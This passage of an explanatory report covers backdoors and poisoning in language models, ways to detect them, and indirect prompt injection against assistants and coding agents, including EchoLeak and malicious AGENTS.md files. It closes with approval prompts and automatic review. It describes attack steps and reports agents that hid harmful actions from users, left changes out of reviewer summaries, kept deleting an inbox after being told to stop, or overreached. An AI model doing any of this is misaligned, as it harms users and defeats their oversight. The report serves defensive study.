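Size seems to help the defender in one study and the attacker in the other. This may be because a brand preference affects every answer on the subject, so later training can shift it, whereas clean data never contains the trigger and so never corrects the model's response to it. But the models also differed in size and training, and neither study compared the two kinds of poison directly.

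The user would have little chance of noticing such a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in which an agent secretly uses one of its tools and gives the user its usual reply. The translator would ask for her unanswered messages and get a correct list, even if the agent had also sent something to a stranger. She could find out only by reading a record of the agent's actions, if she had one.

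### Looking for hidden triggers

In 2026, several groups tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data, and poisoned examples especially well. It gets the model to repeat memorised text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then checks whether a fragment makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give a nearly fixed answer, as a trigger does. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner need not recover all of it.

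Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good detection rate, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 (0.8^13). On a site that hosts thousands of clean models, it would wrongly flag hundreds.

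It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and less well on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, which can take many forms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for one test backdoor, having the model repeat memorised text gave only one related output in 512. The paper's method instead looks for topics close to the trigger. On a model with a trigger based on the word "deployment", its top results were phrases about deployment, though none of them set off the backdoor. Such results would give an investigator a useful clue but no proof.

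A model's weights alone sometimes reveal a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of two small models without running them. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the word or word fragment that ranked highest belonged to the trigger. Khilar then changed the training to hide the trigger from this method, as an attacker might, and the method found none of the next 16. In the eight models where random noise hid the trigger, the backdoor still worked every time.

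Souly and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. This is true when the attacker posts text on the web and waits for a developer to collect it, but less true when the attacker trains a model and offers it for download. That attacker can read about the latest scanner and adjust the model until it passes before publishing it. Khilar's hidden triggers required this kind of control over training.

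Research on *interpretability*, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, gives some reason for optimism. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity into features, a few of which are active at any time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

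A monitor could in principle watch for such a feature while the model runs. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next. To suppress the language switch, the researchers had to turn off features in the channel that carries information from one layer to the next. They also knew the triggers from the start, so the work explains how a known backdoor operates but does not yet show that this method could find an unknown one.

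Removing a backdoor raises the same difficulty. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes how to edit a model's weights so that it ignores a trigger the defender already knows. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown one weakens too. Backdoors that serve the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, so a defender who doesn't know the hidden behaviour would have to guess which task to give the second backdoor.

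### A preference hidden in numbers

Scanners look for something an attacker put there, but training data can also pass on a bias that no reader could find in it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model, which suggests that the numbers carry small traces of the teacher that a near-copy picks up, rather than a general message about the animal.

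In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment to find out how it works. They used 10,000 number sequences for each student and discarded any that contained more than three-digit numbers and the marks between them. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training, and in as much as 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves.

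The effect was fragile and depended on the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In one test, the students trained with a system prompt that called them ChatGPT. With that same prompt, they mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. When the prompt called the same student Qwen, it mentioned wolves in only 0.9%. The name worked much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had designed it as one.

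Whether a preference passed to the students also depended on how the researchers trained them. *LoRA* is a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The preference transferred with a medium-sized add-on, but mostly did not with a very small or very large one. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Some preferences, such as a love of dolphins, did not transfer at all.

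Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on a trait. Their evidence is strong for the models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot check whether the LoRA explanation covers them.

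Nief and colleagues did not test whether a bias against a group of job applicants would spread in the same way as the harmless preference for wolves. If it did, an auditor who read every line of the training data would see only numbers. The auditor could still find the bias by comparing the finished model's choices between groups, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, provided the test used the employer's system prompt.

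### What developers disclose

Most people who depend on a model cannot examine it. The company that makes the translator's email agent probably rents a model through an *API*, a connection that lets its software send text to the model and get text back. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that API access was the most common way of releasing notable models in 2025. With this kind of access, the company never receives the weights, so it cannot run Microsoft's scanner. The company and the translator have to rely on what the developer tells them.

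Developers seem to be telling outsiders less than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, such as where the training data came from. The average score was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

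Part of the fall from 58 to 40 occurred because the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time. But newcomers cannot account for all of the fall, since Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Some companies also clearly withheld information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave figures for its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

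Publishing a model's weights lets anyone scan the model, but its training data can remain undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer downloadable models but averaged only 30 in the transparency index.

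Developers publish even less information about agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index reviewed 30 leading agents and found that those operating a web browser are already highly autonomous and give users few chances to step in. Developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly without publishing the results, so this figure measures what outsiders can see, not how safe the agents are. But customers usually can't find out whether anyone has checked an agent for a backdoor.

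The European Union has begun to demand some of this information. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. On 29 August, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Companies that ignore such a request or give misleading answers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

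The summaries mainly let copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. They could also help researchers judge how exposed a model is to poisoning, for example by showing that it learned from websites where anyone can comment. They will not reveal the poison itself, because they describe the large sources of data and the poison can be a tiny share of the text. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model made up less than two millionths of its training text.

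## Hidden instructions that hijack assistants

Indirect prompt injection is quicker than poisoning training data, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect the text, train a model and release it. Instead, the attacker puts instructions into something a finished model will read while it works. For the translator's email assistant, an ordinary email is enough. The attack doesn't need a planted backdoor, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions.

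### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

When the translator asks which clients are still waiting for an answer, the assistant's software searches her mailbox and combines the software company's system prompt, her question and the emails it found into one long text. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, because the model generates its answer from retrieved documents. The model processes the whole text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next.

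Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that a language model treats everything in its prompt as possible instructions. The software can mark where each part of the prompt begins and ends, and developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a retrieved email. But the markers are also tokens, which an attacker can imitate, and training only makes the model likely to respect them.

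Databases have a similar weakness that programmers know how to fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it should not treat as instructions.

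A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) calls prompt injection "in-band signaling", a telephony term for sending control signals down the same line as the conversation. The comparison explains why developers cannot fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. However, these attacks succeed far less often against some models than others, and software outside the model can limit the damage, so the reader goes too far in considering it laughable to attempt more than cursory prevention.

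A model also cannot simply ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because users often want it to follow them. The translator might tell her agent to do whatever an agency asked in its last email. A coding agent that installs a program has to follow the steps in its README, the introductory file that comes with most software. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes tests in which researchers disguised a harmful step as routine set-up, such as synchronising files. The agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

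A filter that blocked all commands would also make legitimate README files useless. The only difference between the harmful step and the others is that the user would not have wanted it. An agent that carries it out fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because it responds to the attacker's reasons instead of the user's.

### EchoLeak: private files leave through a picture

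Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker didn't need an account at the employee's company or direct access to Copilot.

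The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search then retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them into one prompt. The model followed the attacker's instructions in the email, picking out sensitive details and putting them in a web address in its answer.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker used a picture to get the data out. The chat window automatically loads pictures by requesting each one from its address. This picture's address contained the sensitive details, so the request sent them to the attacker's server.

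Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this route. The table follows Reddy and Gujral's account, which they based on public reports without repeating the attack.

| Step | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot processed the email | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a normal business request to a human |
| Copilot put the email beside private files | No effective separation of outside mail from internal documents | The search could use both to answer the same question |
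| The model put an outside address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter did not recognise one way of writing a link |
| The chat window requested the picture | A list of approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the outside address for it |
| The employee read the answer | Her own judgement | The attacker had instructed Copilot not to mention the email |

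Security researchers call EchoLeak a *zero-click* attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The attack worked only when she asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, so the attacker could not choose when it happened.

She also had almost no chance of noticing the theft, since at most she would have seen a picture that failed to load. Copilot did not show her that it had used a stranger's email, and she could not have changed the filter or the list of approved sites. The theft happened even though Copilot had little autonomy, since it only searched and answered.

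Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The fix blocked this attack. Microsoft reportedly now strips incoming outside email of the kinds of links and pictures the attack used, and lets organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations. But the model still doesn't firmly separate instructions from data, so a new attack might get past the filters another way.

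### A competition with 272,000 attempts

EchoLeak was one attack on one product, so it cannot show how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports results from a public competition. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times.

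In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, and the participant wrote one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a review or a code comment. For example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

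In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer had not revealed it. Participants therefore had to make the agent both take the action and hide it. The other nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often participants hijacked the agents, because they count only attacks that met the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the rule in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the rule in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in roughly 2% of attempts (0.5/0.24). In most of those cases, a careful user might have noticed something odd in its answer, but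 only after the agent had acted.

Agents that used tools such as email or shopping services were the easiest to hijack, at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. But among the three Claude models, the more capable ones resisted attacks better.

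The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the extra filters that some of them normally run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit for attacks that get only one message.

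That is reasonable as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but the averages also include failed attempts by beginners and people testing ideas. A skilled attacker could do better than the average, and a real attacker could also send a second message after seeing the reply to the first.

### What a low rate means after 200 emails

Even a low success rate is dangerous when attacks are repeated, as with the hundred hostile emails to the translator. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The same assumption applies to four of the models in the table.

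| Model | Success rate | At least one success in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 39% | 91% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Over 99% |

Real attempts are probably not independent, because some wordings work much better than others. Suppose that one wording in a hundred works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%. An attacker who sends 200 randomly chosen wordings has a 63% chance of at least one success, but one who picks a single wording at random and sends it 200 times has only about a 1% chance, because that wording is probably one that never works.

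This invented example resembles what happened when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks. Many failed the second time on the same model, so chance plays some part. But on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, far above the original success rates.

Some tasks are also harder to hijack than others. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If they had spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were impossible to hijack, the success rate in the 13 vulnerable scenarios would be about 1.4%, and 200 tries at one of them would have a 94% chance of at least one success. For a scenario picked at random, the chance would be only 33% (0.94 × 13/37), about half the figure in the table.

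Participants also reused attacks that worked. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, produced 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Someone with such a template can expect several successes in a row where others may have none.

Even so, successes against every model increased roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Independent attempts would produce this pattern, but so could a changing mix of skilled and unskilled participants. The pattern does suggest that participants were not running out of attacks when the competition ended. The 63% figure is therefore useful as a warning about repeated attempts, but not for predicting what would happen to a particular mailbox.

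### Do newer models resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

This is probably a real improvement, but the comparison favours the newer model because participants had developed some of the collected attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. Participants in a new competition might find different weaknesses.

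Attacks developed against strong models also worked well on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the collection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against a strong one.

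In 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute found an attack that worked unchanged on several newer models. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), the researchers added a few files to a copy of a widely used software library, including a note that recommended running a particular script as a security check. When they asked coding agents to test the library's security, the agents ran the script, which started a hidden program.

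The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also fooled GPT-5.5 and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Sometimes a newer model noticed that the hidden program did not match its supposed source code, but still ran it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained hidden instructions, both wrongly answered no, so a user who asked the agent to check for manipulation would have been falsely reassured.

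The AI Now Institute argues that no model update can fix this, but its experiment shows only that several updates had not fixed it. The institute also doesn't give a success rate to compare with the competition's. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code had previously stopped a cruder attack that ordered it to delete all the code. Newer models may be better at refusing obviously harmful instructions without being much better at recognising harmful ones that look like part of the job.

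### When the agent can run code

A hijacked Copilot could leak only data it could read. A hijacked coding agent can also install programs and change settings, so an attack can continue after the user has finished the task.

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start work. OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain tasks such as how to run a project's tests, so the agent treats the file as guidance from its user, although anyone who can save a file in that folder can write one.

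On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but instructed Codex to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever Security said its software had stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran.

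Websites can save files to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed the automatic download with a harmless file.

However, *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that Forever Security could not determine how the file got onto the customer's machine. The company's summary makes this unclear. It describes a website planting such a file, then says the attack is not theoretical because the company caught it on a customer's machine. The file was real, but the researchers showed only that a website could have delivered it.

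They then tested the attack on both agents. The table gives their results as reported in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The attacker's AGENTS.md | A CLAUDE.md that the researchers wrote |
| What the agent did | Changed its settings and installed the package | Redirected its requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server |
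| Success rate in Forever Security's tests | Over 90% | About 50% |
| Lasting effect | Later Codex sessions in any folder ran the attacker's command | The researchers could take over the account and send commands to the next session in that folder |

In most of the Codex tests, the researchers used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. They ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. In about a fifth of the Claude Code tests, the researchers could also run code during the same session.

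The figures come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The two tests used different files with different goals, so the figures don't show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to hijack as Claude Code. Forever Security itself says Claude was much harder to fool.

The rates are still far above the 2.5% for coding agents in the competition. One likely reason is that the competition counted every attempt, including the bad ones, while Forever Security repeatedly tested files it already knew could work. Its agents were also reading a file they are supposed to obey, whereas the competition often hid instructions in material such as code comments. It also helped that the attacker's file was long and dull, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package, according to Help Net Security.

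Whatever task the user gave Codex in that folder, Codex would change its settings before starting. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a web browser. The agent could therefore visit a malicious page by itself and download the file that later hijacks it, without the user seeing the page.

#### Whose job is it to fix this?

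Forever Security says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. It advises users not to start agents in Downloads and to read any instruction file they did not write. Codex ignores instruction files in untrusted folders, but working in Downloads is enough to make that folder trusted. OpenAI could change this design so that Downloads is not treated as trusted, which would protect people who have never heard of the attack.

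OpenAI had already responded to a related finding. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md while Codex was setting up a project. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for the human reviewer. OpenAI concluded that this added little risk, because an attacker who controls a library can already run code on the computer.

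That argument does not apply if a website plants the file, because the attacker then starts with only text, and the agent supplies the ability to run code. It might apply to the customer's computer if malware already on it wrote the file. Until the file's origin is known, no one can tell from this case how much new power the agent gave the attacker.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who attack systems to report their weaknesses. To find out what other attackers are doing, Google (2026) searched for phrases typical of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google's researchers used Gemini to classify the results and then checked them by hand.

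Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. Some of the real injections were pranks that told an AI assistant to change its tone. Other website owners tried to improve AI summaries of their pages, promote their businesses or keep AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading.

Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a website owner's experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google's researchers thought these were unlikely to work. They saw little use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

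Google reported a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not say how many pages this involved, so the increase does not show that the attacks were common. The security company Forcepoint published its own examples from live websites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Google's method may also underestimate attackers' skill. Google searched for familiar phrases, but the EchoLeak email used ordinary business language to avoid detection, and the search could miss similar text on a website. The archive also leaves out most social media and contains no private email, so the search could not have found an attack like EchoLeak.

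Attackers have also tried to make money from agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used a fake documentation page to instruct coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other used a website that imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing agents to treat it as the official site.

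Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they could not compare it with the real one. The websites were real, but the payments were made in a controlled test, so they do not show that anyone lost money.

An experiment inside real companies came closer to showing actual harm. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined the documentation websites publish for AI agents. On 120 sites, the documentation pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that would contact the researchers once installed.

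Within an hour, they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The documentation was merely wrong or out of date, and nobody had hidden malicious instructions in it. But an attacker who registered the same names could have supplied malware instead, and the agents' users would have had little reason to suspect a company's official documentation.

In August 2026, an employee of the security company Sophos wrote in SC Media that the threat from hidden instructions was still mostly theoretical, because the best-known examples were demonstrations by researchers. The employee said that no widely recognised catastrophe had yet hit a large organisation, but urged companies to prepare before attackers get better at this.

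Matsuoka examines a more elaborate attack, in which someone plants dormant instructions in many agents and later triggers them to destroy data together. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack up to 5 August 2026, although several of its components had appeared separately. Successful tests of each component do not prove that an attacker could combine them.

The Downloads file appeared after both assessments. It is stronger evidence of criminal intent than most of Google's examples, because it named a specific agent and a working malicious package. But it came from one computer, and the attack did not succeed.

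The lack of reported disasters is good evidence that attackers have not yet caused damage large enough to be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against small thefts, because a victim of an attack like EchoLeak might see only a missing picture. Google's security researchers expect attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents gain abilities that make them worth attacking. Gavish (2026), a member of the company's AI security team, warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem cannot be solved once and then left alone.

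## Asking the user to approve each action

Even the most resistant models follow some hidden instructions, so developers also try to stop harmful actions just before they happen. The most common safeguard is the approval prompt, which makes the translator's agent wait for her permission before it sends or deletes a message. In principle this works whatever caused the harmful action, whether a stranger's email or the agent's misreading of her request. But the designer must have set the agent to ask before that kind of action, and she must recognise that the action is harmful. EchoLeak avoided this safeguard because none of its steps needed the employee's approval.

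### Fewer prompts, wider permissions

An agent that asks for approval of every action can't do much while its user is away. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and command, so developers could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges. Products therefore offer ways to make the agent ask less often.

| Form of permission | What the translator does | Who decides about the next email |
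|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Clicks "allow" for each message | She does |
| Allow for a session | Clicks "don't ask again" once | Nobody, until the session ends |
| Allow by rule | Sets "existing clients: allow; new addresses: ask; deletion: never" | Her rule, or she does if the rule is "ask" |
| Let a second model decide | Switches on automatic review | The second model, which may pass doubtful cases to her |

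Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Devin, a coding agent, does this before it starts and asks again when the code is ready, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for user permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. They found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, especially between the academic proposals and the commercial products.

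All of these forms depend on software that blocks the action until someone has decided. Simply telling the agent to ask first is much weaker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

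### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report faults. In 158 reports, the agent had caused confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or destroying personal documents. Another 49 described working attacks, and the remaining 83 described weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage.

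The researchers then looked for causes, and a report could have several. The model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions in 168 reports, the safeguards in its surrounding software fell short in 218, and the user's review was a contributing cause in 105.

In 80 of the 105 reports counted as failures of user review, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Programmers call this "YOLO mode", for "you only live once", and they turn it on because approving each action can mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

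In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever the script contains. In another example, Codex needs approval to replace one word in one file, and the user is shown a dense shell script. One of the options is to approve it and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the agent can access.

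These reports show two ways a prompt can become useless. People who get too many prompts switch them off, and people who keep them on may have no way of knowing what they are allowing. The reports can't show how often prompts fail, because hardly anyone posts about harm they prevented by clicking "deny".

### Why Anthropic stopped asking by default

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The company attributes these rates to *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them.

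A high approval rate does not prove that users ignore prompts. If 97 commands out of 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach. The 39% figure shows that users read plans, but it is not evidence that they ignore prompts.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research company to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

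Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% when they had barely started. Perhaps they could not understand the commands, or did not care what happened in a test environment that held none of their own work. A developer who could lose a real database might check the commands more carefully.

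The results also suggest that a person adds little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and testers refused only six of those.

#### How the second model decides

In auto mode, searches and file reads go ahead without a check by the second model, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can normally undo. The second model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged.

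Claude Code's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the check's decision, and an attacker's hidden text does not reach it directly. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

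In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to the code has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

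Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully, but it concluded that few people do. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. It launched auto mode as an option in March 2026 and in August made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

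The company sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption, so independent tests would be valuable. Some of its other evidence is weaker than the experiment with testers. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

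Anthropic also commissioned a test of indirect prompt injection in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. Attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode or any approval prompts, so the test is stronger evidence that the models resist injection than that the reviewer stops it.

### Rules that users write in advance

Rules seem to resolve the dilemma. A user who decides once that the agent may never delete anything gets no prompts about deletion and needs no second model to guess what she wants. Yan tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Yan preregistered the study, recording the planned analysis before collecting the main data.

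Participants spent about eleven minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, and the participant's stated tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. The assistant wanted to:

- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 of travel insurance
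- buy a $25 lounge pass
- permanently delete an old timesheet
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- read recent bank transactions
- read private messages

No attacker was involved. All participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but the three groups gave permission in different ways. The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

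| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

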